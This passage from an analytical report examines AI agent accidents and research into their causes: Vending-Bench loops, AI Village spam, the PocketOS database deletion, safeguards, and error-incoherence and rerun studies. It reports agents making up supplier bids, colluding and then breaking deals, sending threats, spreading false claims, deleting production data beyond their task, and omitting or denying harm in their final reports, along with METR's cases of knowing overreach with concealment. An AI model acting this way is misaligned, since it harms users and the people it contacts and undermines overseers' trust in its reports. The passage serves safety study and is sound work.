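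One run of OpenAI's o3-mini comes closer to the basic loop. The model began writing its tool calls as ordinary sentences, which the harness couldn't carry out, so the harness prompted it to continue and the model wrote another sentence. This went on for about 1,300 messages, achieving nothing, until the simulation ended. If half of those messages came from the model, and it read the 30,000 tokens of history that the harness allowed for each one, it read about 19.5 million tokens in total. At $5 per million, that would cost about $98.

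Claude 3.5 Haiku's loop would have been the worst for an outsider. It checked its stock only once, before the goods arrived, and then accused the supplier of charging it and delivering nothing. It emailed the supplier every day with threats of legal action, shortened the deadline from 30 days to one second, and demanded $30,926.50. A language model was playing the supplier, but in a real business a person would have received those emails.

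Running out of memory doesn't explain these breakdowns. Sonnet stopped selling an average of 51 days after its memory filled up, and across the models, the day memory filled up was barely correlated with the day sales stopped (0.17). Some breakdowns were also temporary. One run of Gemini 2.0 Flash produced hundreds of despairing messages, then responded to the date on a delivery email by restocking the machine, and made some sales.

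Newer models seem to do much better. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a later version of the benchmark that lasts a full simulated year and adds dishonest or otherwise adversarial suppliers. *AutoVend* (2026) mentions another version, the Arena, in which several agents compete, each with one machine. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 set a record in competitive runs with an average final balance of $11,182. It also made up supplier bids, broke agreements with its rivals and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. Vending Times's *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon undercut it.

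These are coherent ways of making money, some of them dishonest, rather than meltdowns. The average can be high even if a run fails, so the results don't prove that loops have disappeared. But a high average would be hard to reach if many agents abandoned their businesses after three weeks and earned nothing for the rest of the year.

### Emails from AI Village

Agents in AI Village, a public experiment run by the non-profit Sage, sent unwanted email to real people. In the experiment, several agents, each with a computer and an email account, work towards goals such as raising money for charity. According to AI Digest's *How the AI Village works*, the agents run for 20 hours a week, during which the organisers typically send an opening message and one to four more.

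In autumn 2025, the goals in AI Village included reducing global poverty and creating a popular puzzle game. According to AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists within two weeks. They had invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (Willison, 2025) quotes an earlier version of the post that counted 300 emails as sent, which overstates how many people were affected.

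Most of the emails contained false claims, which grew as the agents sent more of them. The charity Heifer International had declined to use a benefits-screening tool that the agents had built. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool. After dozens of emails, Claude Opus 4.1 claimed that Heifer was deploying the tool around the world, even though the agent's own notes recorded the rejection. In the emails about the puzzle game, AI Village found that false claims typically began after five to ten messages. The agents' beliefs became less accurate as they repeated themselves, because they based each new email on earlier exaggerations.

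The project's best-known email involved no errors of this kind. On Christmas Day 2025, the agents' goal was to do random acts of kindness. According to Willison's reconstruction from the project's logs, Claude Opus 4.5 emailed the programmer Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go language, to thank him for his work. The agent found his address in the public record of a code change, wrote six paragraphs, and checked that the email was in its "Sent" folder. It had already written to two other well-known programmers that morning and was looking for a fourth. Pike responded with a furious public post.

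*Rob Pike Angered by 'AI Slop' Spam Sent By Agent Experiment* quotes AI Village's website as describing "hundreds" of appreciation emails to programmers and educators. It is unclear how many arrived. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, thought the emails had wasted little of anyone's time, but acknowledged that the organisers should have acted sooner. They changed the agents' instructions to rule out unsolicited email. Willison objected that no human had reviewed the messages before they went to strangers, so fewer factual errors would not have answered his objection.

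The agents that sent the Christmas emails were roughly following a vague goal, so the emails were not a derailment. Comparing them with the autumn emails gives reason to doubt that better models will solve the problem. The autumn agents were confused about addresses, so most of the people they meant to contact never received the emails. Opus 4.5 looked up a real address and reached its target.

### The OpenClaw message flood

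Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, had been using OpenClaw to send himself a daily news digest when he gave it access to Apple's iMessage. The agent then sent more than 500 messages to Boyd and his wife and spammed some of his other contacts, according to *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Star.

The account comes from Boyd, and the report doesn't explain why the agent kept sending messages. The agent may have been stuck in a retry loop because it failed to register that a message had gone out. Or it may have read its own messages as new ones that needed an answer, as Flux did. Without a log, no one can tell whether the model or the harness was at fault. Boyd blamed the software, which he called rudimentary, and patched its code himself. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, responded to criticism of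 the program by saying it was unfinished and meant for technically skilled users.

### When repetition does damage

A loop does lasting harm mostly when repeating its action has further effects. Rereading a file changes nothing, and deleting a folder that is already gone produces an error, so these loops just waste tokens and time. Messages, orders and payments take effect every time, so 500 attempts can do 500 times the damage of one. Loops that start background processes fall in between, because each process uses few of the machine's resources but keeps running.

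The claim that confused agents are harmless therefore fits loops better than other forms of derailment. The known cases involve wasted tokens, leftover scripts, annoyed recipients and false claims about a charity, but no destroyed database. Escalating repair is more dangerous because each attempt is more drastic than the last. A loop also gives the agent's owner time to react. With the prices and growth of the record assumed above, a $50 spending limit would stop an uncached loop after 99 calls. The PocketOS deletion took a single request, so no spending limit would have stopped it.

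People affected by someone else's looping agent have fewer options. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a price-monitoring agent that overwhelms another company's service. That company can see the requests and may be able to block them, but it can't see who operates the agent. Pike could trace the email he received because AI Village had signed it, but a badly configured agent might not sign its messages.

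Chocron and colleagues propose a way to find an agent's operator. An authorised body, such as a platform's abuse team, places a distinctive string in something the agent will read, such as a made-up reference number in a reply to its email. The company that hosts the model then searches its logs from that time for the string and identifies the customer. In tests with operators who weren't trying to hide, this worked almost every time. The method requires the hosting company's cooperation and can't trace an agent whose operator runs the model on their own machines.

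## What makes a wrong step costly

The agent that deleted PocketOS's database sent its request to Railway's API, the interface for programs, and Railway deleted the storage volume immediately. According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, Railway would have kept the data for 48 hours if somebody had deleted the volume in its dashboard, so Crane could have reversed the same mistake that afternoon. How much harm a wrong step does depends largely on what the agent can reach, whether anyone can undo the action, whether the backups survive it, and how soon somebody notices.

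### What the agent can reach

Zhong and colleagues found that 42% of the harmful cases in their collection involved damage outside the project the agent was working on. The damage affected system files in 15% of the harmful cases, the user's other files in 14%, and secrets such as passwords in 13%. While trying to fix a missing header file, a small part of a program's source code, one agent removed all the tools for building the program.

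Confining agents to the project folder would prevent much of this, but not the 58% of cases where the damage stayed inside the project. It also interferes with ordinary work, because programs read settings from the user's home directory and installers write to shared folders. In 41 of the 290 reports, the sandbox did not suit the task. Some sandboxes blocked test suites and builds, while others let the agent delete the project's own files. Many harnesses offer to rerun a blocked command outside the sandbox, and users who see that offer repeatedly tend to turn the sandbox off. One Cursor user turned off delete protection to let the agent remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

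Limiting the agent's credentials is often more practical, since most development work doesn't need live data. Wang and colleagues recommend keeping production credentials in an account the agent can't use. They also tested checks on the agent's tools, including lists of permitted actions, narrowly scoped credentials and spending caps. The five models caused harm in 26 of 730 sessions (3.6%) with these checks in place, and in 98 of 352 (28%) in variants designed to get past them. The variants cover only some of the same replications, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but such checks evidently protect better against accidents than against a determined attacker.

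### Whether anyone can undo the action

In Zhong and colleagues' study, 40% of the cases with a known outcome were unrecoverable. The user lost everything affected in 23% and part of it in 17%. Another 29% took substantial work to repair, for instance from backups, and 31% were easy to reverse. These figures probably overstate how often damage is permanent, because someone who restores a file in a minute has little reason to report it.

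No software can reverse a leak. A company can replace a stolen password, but it can't take back what somebody has already read. A deletion can be reversed if the system's designers allow for it. A soft delete, for example, hides the data first and erases it only after a delay.

Railway already had soft deletes when PocketOS lost its database. An earlier post by Abdelwahab includes simplified code that delays the deletion of a volume by default. But this protection did not cover deletions through the API, and Railway's staff knew that. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's forum, a customer asked about a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. An employee replied that API deletions were immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. After the incident, Railway extended the window to the API.

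The delay helps only when someone deletes a whole volume. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another customer had lost data through a command inside the database that removes a group of tables and everything that depends on it. The customer asked for the same rescue as PocketOS but was told that the two situations were very different, because Railway's snapshot guards against the deletion of a volume. Claude Opus 5 also used a command inside the database when it reset a live website's data. The command emptied the tables but left the storage in place, so a delay on deleting volumes wouldn't have helped.

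YoloFS, an experimental file system by Zhong and colleagues, lets agents see and reverse the effects of their commands. It keeps all of an agent's changes apart from the real files, and only the user can make them permanent. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS asks the user before the agent opens files in places the user hasn't yet approved.

In each of the 11 test projects, a routine command had hidden side effects. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten projects and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it undid the damage in eight. For example, when a code formatter deleted two documentation files, Claude Code reversed the changes, read the script and concluded that it was destructive.

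In one of the other three cases, a script copied the source code to a staging folder and then deleted the original, and the agent took this for normal deployment. The real files were still intact, so a user could have rejected the changes.

These projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, and an unexpected deletion would be harder to spot among the thousands of files that a large build can change. YoloFS also covers only files on the user's machine, so it could not have held back the PocketOS agent's request, which deleted data on Railway's servers.

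### Backups that disappear with the original

A backup protects data only from events that don't destroy the backup too. Suppose a database has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being deleted in a given year, and a backup stored elsewhere has the same chance, independently. The chance of losing both in the same year is then one in a million. If the backup is on the same volume as the database, deleting the volume removes both, so the chance of losing both is 1 in 1,000. Such a backup still helps if someone empties a table by mistake.

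Keeping more backups doesn't protect data if one deletion can remove them all. According to Railway's *Backups*, documentation from before the incident, customers could schedule daily backups kept for 6 days, weekly ones kept for 27 days and monthly ones kept for 89 days. A customer who used all three schedules would have had about a dozen copies, but deleting the volume would have deleted every copy, as Crane reports happened to PocketOS.

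Backup copies in several places can still share a weakness. In 2024, Google Cloud deleted the infrastructure of an Australian fund worth $124 billion. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024), the fund had copies in more than one region, but these did not protect it from the deletion. A backup with another company saved the data. At DataTalks.Club, the agent's command also removed the automatic backups, and recovery depended on a copy that only AWS staff could see.

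Railway now delays deleting a volume's backups as well as the volume itself, according to a summary of Abdelwahab's account. The company is also making it easier to restrict tokens, and lets agents connect with short-lived tokens instead of permanent ones stored on disk. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* quotes Abdelwahab as saying that what happened to PocketOS "can’t happen moving forward". That claim is reasonable if he means immediate deletion through the API. But the delay gives customers two days to react, and after that they still depend on a backup stored elsewhere.

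### How soon anyone notices

PocketOS lost its database on a Friday afternoon. A 48-hour window would have closed on Sunday afternoon, before most offices reopen. Crane knew about the deletion well before then, but someone whose business was closed for the weekend might not have.

Slow discovery also leaves fewer clean backups. On Railway's backup schedules, if an agent corrupts some records and nobody notices for ten days, every daily backup contains the damage. The newest clean copy is a weekly one, from up to a week before the corruption. After 89 days, no clean copy is left. Restoring an old backup also means merging in the records the business has added since.

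In Zhong and colleagues' cases where it is known whether users noticed the harm, 83% noticed immediately, 10% noticed later, and the rest never did. Deleted code is especially easy to miss because removing faulty code can also make its error messages disappear.

In most of the reports that show the agent's reaction, the agent kept working without detecting the damage, so it gave no early warning. A few agents gave false accounts of their work, including one that claimed to have fixed every bug when it had fixed none.

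In their replications, Wang and colleagues found a similar problem in the agents' final messages. Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions (57%), and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 18 of 49 (37%). These counts combine omissions and denials, so they don't show how often the agents said something false.

Many of these agents probably didn't know that they had done harm. Wang and colleagues had a model review 164 harmful sessions by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In 64 of them, the agent had read a tool output that showed the hazard, such as a list of empty placeholder files, before it acted. The agent didn't name the hazard before acting in any of the 164 sessions. An agent that never recognised a danger is unlikely to mention the harm in its summary. Whether the agent missed the harm or hid it, a separate program should check the system, for example by counting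 the rows in important tables after each run.

### Asking a person first

Many harnesses prompt the user to approve risky actions. This worked better than most alternatives in Wang and colleagues' tests. The table combines the results of all five models for each kind of safeguard.

| Safeguard | Harmful sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels for the model | 26 of 198 | 13% |
| Checks on tools, such as narrow credentials | 26 of 730 | 3.6% |
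| Tracking where data came from | 0 of 141 | 0% |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | 0% |

Each safeguard was tested on different replications, so the table can't be used to rank them. The confirmation result comes from only 27 sessions per model. It is also close to a best case, because the simulated user approved only actions the task called for and, being a program, didn't get tired or distracted.

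Requiring an agent to ask for confirmation seems to reduce the number of tasks it completes. GPT-5.6-luna completed 7 of 27 tasks (26%) when it had to ask, compared with 94 of 234 (40%) with no safeguard. The difference is uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for 7 out of 27 runs from about 13% to 45%, and the two groups contain different tasks. But some loss is plausible, because an agent that can't get permission for the quickest route has to find another and may run out of turns first.

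Real users also suffer from approval fatigue, which means they stop reading requests after seeing too many. Zhong and colleagues describe sessions with hundreds of approval requests. If a session has 300 requests and one request in 3,000 is dangerous, the user sees a dangerous one about once in ten sessions. Approving every request without reading it is then almost always the right choice, and it saves a lot of time.

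Some users turn approval prompts off. In 80 of the 290 reports, the agent's actions went through on automatic approval. In 31, the user saw a prompt that didn't explain what the action would do. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in that file, so even an attentive reviewer can't judge the request without opening the file.

YoloFS reduces the number of prompts by letting the agent change files freely and asking the user to review the result. On 112 simple file tasks, Claude Code needed the user an average of 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it, and completed nearly all the tasks either way. OpenAI's Codex also averaged 0.4 without YoloFS, so other designs can keep the number low. In these tests, a program answered the prompts and always allowed the action, so it is still unknown whether people would read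 the final list of changes more carefully than they read prompts.

### Whether this is ordinary engineering failure

One could object that this has little to do with agents. People deleted live databases before agents existed, and Google Cloud's deletion of the Australian fund's data is a much larger example. Amazon makes a similar argument about Kiro. The remedies are old too. Wang and colleagues recommend least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access its job requires, and cite a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder.

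The objection is mostly right about the size of a loss. An engineer who sent the same request with the same token would have deleted the same volume and backups. The objection is weaker on how often wrong steps happen. In Wang and colleagues' replications, harm depended far more on the situation than on the model. That doesn't prove the environment is to blame, because all five models were recent and the researchers didn't give the same tasks to human engineers. The result shows that these models tend to fail in the same situations, but not whether people would too. Older and weaker models also caused harm in replications where these five did not, so the choice of model clearly matters when the models vary more.

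Agents also put more strain on the usual protections. They can run hundreds of commands in a session, which gives them many chances to make a mistake and gives a reviewer too much to read. An engineer who wipes a database will usually notice and raise the alarm, whereas an agent may report that the job is done. Because many companies use the same few models, a mistake that one model makes reliably can recur at every company that uses it. Good engineering can limit the damage in each case, but it has to allow for agents that make mistakes quickly and often don't report them.

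### The television season that an agent may not have deleted

In autumn 2026, the Swedish broadcaster TV4 postponed a season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* to 2027, about five weeks before its premiere, because the finished edit had disappeared. The newspaper Aftonbladet cited anonymous sources saying that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted the season. Other outlets repeated the story the same day, including TechRadar in *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show*.

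Within hours, TV4 disputed that an AI agent had deleted the season. According to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* ("An AI agent deleted the edited season of the Swedish reality show The Challenge"), the broadcaster first said it knew nothing about an AI agent. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then denied that an agent had acted independently. That afternoon, TV4 announced that its inquiry had traced the loss to human error at Mastiff, "not AI". Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* includes this finding, but its headline still attributes the deletion to an agent.

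The inquiry leaves some doubt because TV4 has not published the details, and "human error" could include an employee giving an agent access it shouldn't have had. Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* reports that Lindqvist did not rule out AI involvement. Still, the only evidence implicating an agent is anonymous, and the only named investigation contradicts it, so the case shouldn't count as an agent accident unless new evidence appears.

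According to all the accounts, the loss was so expensive because Mastiff's backup system failed, so hundreds of people have to edit the season again. They can do so only because the raw footage survived.

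## Whether the destructive agents were incoherent

An accident report usually records the destructive command but not what led the model to choose it. The PocketOS agent, for instance, deleted a live database with an access token it had found in an unrelated file. It may have lost track of which environment it was working in. It may have followed a sensible plan without checking a fact the plan relied on. Or it may have realised that nobody had given it the token for this purpose and gone ahead anyway. The argument that derailed agents are harmless is about confused agents, so it gives little reassurance if most destructive agents were pursuing their task competently.

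### Three readings of an accident

A derailed agent would have lost track of its task, its instructions or the state of the system before it did the damage. The OpenClaw agent that cleared Summer Yue's inbox fits this description best, if compaction did remove her instruction.

In coherent carelessness, the agent understands its task, remembers its limits and follows a sensible plan, but never checks a fact on which the plan depends. The Claude Opus 5 agent that reset a live website while comparing database structures seems to have failed this way. Carelessness overlaps with derailment because a careless agent also acts on a false belief about the system, but less has gone wrong. Correcting one fact should be enough to put a careless agent right, but not an agent that has forgotten its task.

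An agent commits knowing overreach when it recognises that a step is dangerous or exceeds what the user allowed, and takes it anyway. An agent that notes a password belongs to somebody else and then logs in with it would be a clear case.

Researchers can test these readings by running the same job again. A careless agent should cause the same harm repeatedly, because the model will probably make the same assumption each time. An agent that made a random slip should usually do the job correctly on the next attempt. A warning about the hazard should help a careless agent but not one that already knew about it, and a reminder of the user's rule should help an agent that had lost track of the rule.

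### Measuring whether errors repeat

Hägele and colleagues developed a measure of how much a model's errors vary between attempts at the same task. Suppose the right answer to a multiple-choice question is C. A model that answers B every time makes a consistent error, which statisticians call bias. If it switches between A, B and D, it is wrong just as often, but part of its error is now variance, the spread of its answers around their average. The measure relies on a standard decomposition:

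error = bias² + variance

Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same error every time and 1 if its errors have no consistent direction.

The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open-weight models in several sizes. The tasks included questions about science, general knowledge, and the model's own attitudes, such as whether it would accept changes to its goals. They also included SWE-bench, an agent task in which the model repairs real software bugs and unit tests check its code. The researchers generally collected at least 30 attempts at each question or bug.

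On every task, error-incoherence was higher in the groups with longer attempts, whether the researchers grouped questions by how long the models reasoned or bugs by how many actions the agents took. For questions about attitudes that had no fixed answer options, the researchers measured only how much the answers varied in meaning, and this variation also increased with length. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time.

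Larger models did not reliably make more consistent errors. In the Qwen3 family, errors became more consistent with size on easy questions, but on the hardest questions they stayed about as inconsistent or became more so, though this trend is noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the goal sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

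Hägele and colleagues illustrate the kind of accident they expect with an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down. None of the documented deletions looks much like that. The agents were usually still working on their assigned task, or something closely related, when they destroyed the data.

### One kind of harm over many runs

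In an accident, the outcome that matters is often a simple yes or no. Score a run 1 if it destroys the data and 0 if it doesn't, so that the correct score is always 0. If each run causes harm with probability p, the average score is p and the squared bias is p². The variance of the scores is p(1−p). The total error is therefore

p² + p(1−p) = p

and error-incoherence is

p(1−p) / p = 1−p.

This is the formula that Hägele and colleagues apply to each unit test on SWE-bench, with a failed test in place of the harm.

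| Chance of harm per run (p) | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | 0.95 |

For a single yes-or-no harm, error-incoherence depends only on the harm rate. An agent that wipes a database in nine runs out of ten scores 0.1, even if the same misleading folder name confuses it each time, while an agent that deliberately breaks a rule in one run out of 20 scores 0.95. A low score rules out random slips as the main cause, but the agent could still be careless, knowingly overstepping its authority, or confused in a way that the situation reliably produces.

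The measure becomes more informative when it covers several situations. If situation i causes harm with probability pᵢ, error-incoherence across all of them is

1 − Σpᵢ² / Σpᵢ.

Suppose an agent works in four situations and causes harm in a quarter of its runs overall. If each situation has a 25% chance of harm, the agent is unpredictable and its error-incoherence is 0.75. If one situation always leads to harm and the other three never do, its error-incoherence is 0, and it has a specific weakness that an engineer could find and fix.

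Wang and colleagues ran GPT-5.6-luna 30 or 60 times on each of 15 replications of incidents, so error-incoherence can be calculated for them. The model caused harm every time in four replications, never in five, and in 40% to 93% of sessions in the other six. The average across the 15 is 57%, so if every replication had carried the same risk, error-incoherence would have been 0.43. With the actual rates it is only about 0.10, or 0.13 without the three replications that involve malicious tools, so the model's harmful behaviour in these situations was highly predictable.

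The calculation does not cover the five replications without harm, because they add nothing to either sum. Three of them recreate well-known accidents: the Replit deletion, the Kiro deletion and the cleared OpenClaw inbox. Wang and colleagues estimate that 30 sessions without harm are compatible with a harm rate of up to 11%. If the model causes one of these accidents at a rate of 11% or less, its error-incoherence there is at least 0.89. The most discussed accidents could therefore be rare failures for this model, even though its failures in the other replications are not rare.

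Whether a failure is rare or repeatable affects which safeguards work. Suppose a harness has the model decide five times whether to run a risky command, and runs it only if the model approves it at least three times. If the model approves a harmful command 5% of the time and the attempts are independent, the vote reduces the risk to about 0.1%. If the model approves it 90% of the time, the vote increases the risk to 99%. A repeatable error requires a check that doesn't rely on the model's assumption, such as a program that looks up which database the command will change.

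### What critics of the measure dispute

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that the technical definition of incoherence is uninteresting and that the paper and its publicity conflate it with the everyday meaning. In everyday use, an incoherent agent acts at cross purposes with itself. Under the technical definition, an agent that fails at a job once in 1,000 runs has an error-incoherence of 0.999, though nobody would call it a mess.

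Hägele and colleagues have since changed their wording to "error incoherence" and explained that they are interested in what errors look like, not in how often they occur. This answers the complaint about the name. But the measure is based only on outcomes, so it is still unclear whether we can infer much about an agent's goals from inconsistent errors.

One part of the paper, a small survey from Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 essay, also still uses the everyday meaning of "incoherent". Six people ranked 60 machines, organisms, humans and institutions by how well a consistent set of goals explains their behaviour, and five others ranked them by intelligence. The entities that seemed more intelligent tended to seem less coherent. A large company might rank low for coherence because its departments work against each other, even if it makes the same mistakes every year. The survey therefore can't confirm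 the results on variance, and the opinions of 11 people would be weak evidence in any case.

The objection about meaning is largely right for the accidents. The agent at DataTalks.Club followed a consistent plan to remove duplicate resources, whether the deletion was a one-off or would recur in every run. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the single number combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and fixes.

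Difficulty could also explain why error-incoherence rises with reasoning length, since models reason longer on hard questions and may also answer them less consistently. To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer attempts had less consistent errors, although both halves were about equally accurate.

This comparison holds the question constant, but it doesn't show that long reasoning derails a model. A question may have one wrong answer that looks right after brief reasoning and several others that look right only after long reasoning. Longer attempts would then end in a wider range of wrong answers because of how the question is built.

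A better test of whether longer reasoning causes incoherence is to make the models reason longer. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. They suggest that a larger budget helps models notice and correct errors. So an unusually long attempt may be a sign that the model is struggling rather than the cause.

The SWE-bench result is the most relevant to agents that delete data because it concerns tool use. On SWE-bench too, attempts with more actions than usual had less consistent results. But the experiments measured failed unit tests rather than destroyed databases, and they date from the summer of 2025.

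### Rerunning the harmful step

Wang and colleagues tested more directly whether harmful actions were slips. For each of the 208 harmful sessions they edited, they returned to the first harmful step and had the same model choose its action again. They did this five times with the record unchanged, and also after each of several single edits, such as adding a warning about the hazard, repeating the user's rule or removing the task's request for the step.

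An edit counted as removing a cause if it at least halved the harm by a clear margin and a neutral note of the same length in the same place did not. The sessions fall into four groups.

| Result of the reruns | Sessions |
|---|---|
| At least one edit removed a cause of the harm | 118 |
| The model chose the harmful step in at least four of five reruns, and no edit helped | 42 |
| Rare slip | 14 |
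| None of these | 34 |

In 160 of the 208 sessions (77%), shown in the first two rows, the model chose the harmful step again in most unedited reruns. Only 14 sessions (7%) were rare slips, nine of them from DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

The definition of a rare slip is strict, however. The model had to choose the harmful step in fewer than three of the five reruns and in none of three further ones. A step that the model takes 30% of the time would meet this condition in only about 29% of cases. Chance may therefore have played a large part in some of the 34 unclassified sessions too. If it did in all of them, slips would still account for only 48 sessions, or 23%.

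The edits also show why agents took the step. In 63 sessions, removing the task's request for the step, or the pressure to complete it, lowered the harm. In 53, a warning helped whether it came early or just before the step, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a sign that the agent had never seen the hazard. One or both of these causes applied in 94 of the 118 sessions where an edit worked. Repeating the rule helped in 32 sessions, including 13 of the 34 from Claude Sonnet 4.6. The counts overlap because 62 sessions had more than one cause.

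Most of this fits coherent carelessness. The agents were doing what the task called for and didn't realise what the step would destroy. But the reruns keep the earlier part of the record, including any confusion in it. Suppose an agent wrongly concluded that a backup exists and wrote this down. If researchers rerun only the final deletion, the agent will probably delete the original every time. The harm then looks repeatable, although the false conclusion may have been a slip that the agent would rarely make if the whole task were rerun.

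Repeating the whole run avoids this problem, and the four replications in which GPT-5.6-luna always caused harm are good evidence that no early slip was necessary. If random slips caused most of the harm, five models from four companies would also be unlikely to fail so consistently in the same places. An incident's root-cause label explained only 18% of the variation in harm rates, compared with 75% for the individual replication, so a label such as "wrong target" or "unchecked authority" is a poor guide to whether a model will fail in a particular case.

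### Changing what the agent knows

Wang and colleagues tested hazard notes and restated rules on whole sessions, and their results also help distinguish the three interpretations. The table shows the range of harm rates across the five models.

| Change | Sessions with harm |
|---|---|
| None | 85–98% |
| Neutral note after each tool output | 83–98% |
| User's rule restated in the request | 67–80% |
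| Note stating the fact that creates the hazard | 58–82% |
| Note stating the hazard and its consequence | 2–62% |

Restating the rule helped little, which is evidence against forgotten instructions being the main cause. The agents could read the rule but apparently did not realise that the next command would break it. For example, an agent told not to change production data may run the tests without realising that they use the production database. Not every replication includes a rule, so this row covers fewer situations than the others.

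Adding the consequence to the note cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's harm rate from 58% to 2%. Such a drop is hard to explain if the model had understood the danger and accepted it.

For at least one model, though, the harm rate remained at 62% even when the consequence was spelled out, so missing information can't fully explain that model's behavior. Pressure may contribute, since removing it from the task reduced GPT-5.6-sol's harm rate to 16%.

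The choice of replications made the tests more likely to find carelessness than slips. Each model ran these tests only on the seven to 11 replications where it had already caused harm in at least two of three sessions. A failure that occurs in 90% of runs has a 97% chance of meeting that condition, while one that occurs in 5% of runs has less than a 1% chance. The results therefore explain failures that a model repeats but give hardly any information about rare ones.

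### Agents that may have known

In these experiments, agents most plausibly overreached knowingly in the 42 sessions where no edit helped. Wang and colleagues call this group "saw the hazard, acted anyway". Of the 42 sessions, 37 came from Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and none came from GPT-5.6-luna.

"Saw" here means only that the hazard was in the text the model had received. A model can process a warning without connecting it to its next command. This more innocent explanation fits the transcripts of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, in which the agents never named the hazard before causing harm. In 15 of those 164 sessions, the agent quoted the evidence for the hazard but did not treat it as a risk.

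Still, the silence is imperfect evidence, because a model doesn't write down everything that influences its choice. Also, an agent that deletes data right after a plain warning is at least reckless, rather than just failing to check something. If its instructions forbid the deletion, it makes little difference to the user whether the agent was reckless or knowingly overstepped.

Evidence of knowing overreach is firmer outside the replications. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. Each case has an overreach score, for how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and a deception score, for what it did to avoid detection or hide its actions. Both scores use four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent.

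Of the 44 incidents, 25 (57%) involve both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs. Deliberate concealment is hard to reconcile with derailment, because to hide an action, an agent has to know what it did and that the user would object.

These scores show that agents sometimes knowingly overreach, but not how often this causes accidents. METR selected incidents in which agents had acted against their users' intentions, which excluded agents that were merely careless. Eighteen came from METR's own capability evaluations, where it chose the most interesting-looking of more than 100 cheating solutions. Another 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports the company publishes with its models. A model assigned the scores within each tier,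 often from a short public description.

The scores also don't measure damage. Within a tier, the overreach score depends on how hard it would be for a person to achieve the same thing. An agent that wipes a company's database with a single command that its account allows could therefore score lower than one that uses an elaborate method to cheat on a test. The incidents are a reason not to assume that every harmful agent is merely careless, but they can't show what the PocketOS or Replit agent knew.

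### Long runs that the experiments miss

The experiments that support carelessness as the explanation all use short sessions, with median lengths of three to 12 turns, whereas Hägele and colleagues allowed up to 250 messages on SWE-bench. If errors become less consistent as runs get longer, these replications cover the range in which errors are most consistent. Their low error-incoherence therefore doesn't contradict the SWE-bench result, and it may not hold for an agent that has been working for eight hours.

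Counting harmful sessions also makes repeatable failures look more typical than they are. Suppose agents encounter two kinds of trap equally often, and the first catches them 90% of the time and the second 5%. About 95% of the harmful sessions will then come from the first. But if the second is 18 times as common in ordinary work, both cause the same amount of harm there. Wang and colleagues don't measure how common each kind of trap is, so rare slips could cause a larger share of real accidents than 14 of 208.

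The incidents that Wang and colleagues could not reproduce are another reason for caution. Twelve remained after every attempt to fix the replication, and seven of those were destructive actions or cloud operations, including versions of the Kiro deletion and the Terraform deletion at DataTalks.Club. The reports of these incidents leave out most of what happened before the harmful command. If the agents had derailed over a long run, the cause of the harm would be in the missing part.

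It's also possible that newer models have stopped making the mistake, or that the report left out a simple detail, as happened with many attacks that the researchers reproduced later. But three other replications caused harm only once the agents had more turns, because the reported damage came at the end of a chain of steps too long for a short session.

Coherent carelessness is therefore the best explanation for accidents like the one with the shared test database, where an ordinary task leads the agent directly to a hazard. The evidence for it is much weaker in the case of the OpenClaw inbox or the eight-hour debugging session in which a developer lost 23 days of work. A company that holds the full record of such a run could restart it from several points. If the agent behaved well when restarted at turn 50 but caused the same damage from turn 200, it must have gone wrong between those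 points, and the company could check the record for what the agent had read and written in those 150 turns.

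## Whether derailment exchanges deliberate danger for accident risk

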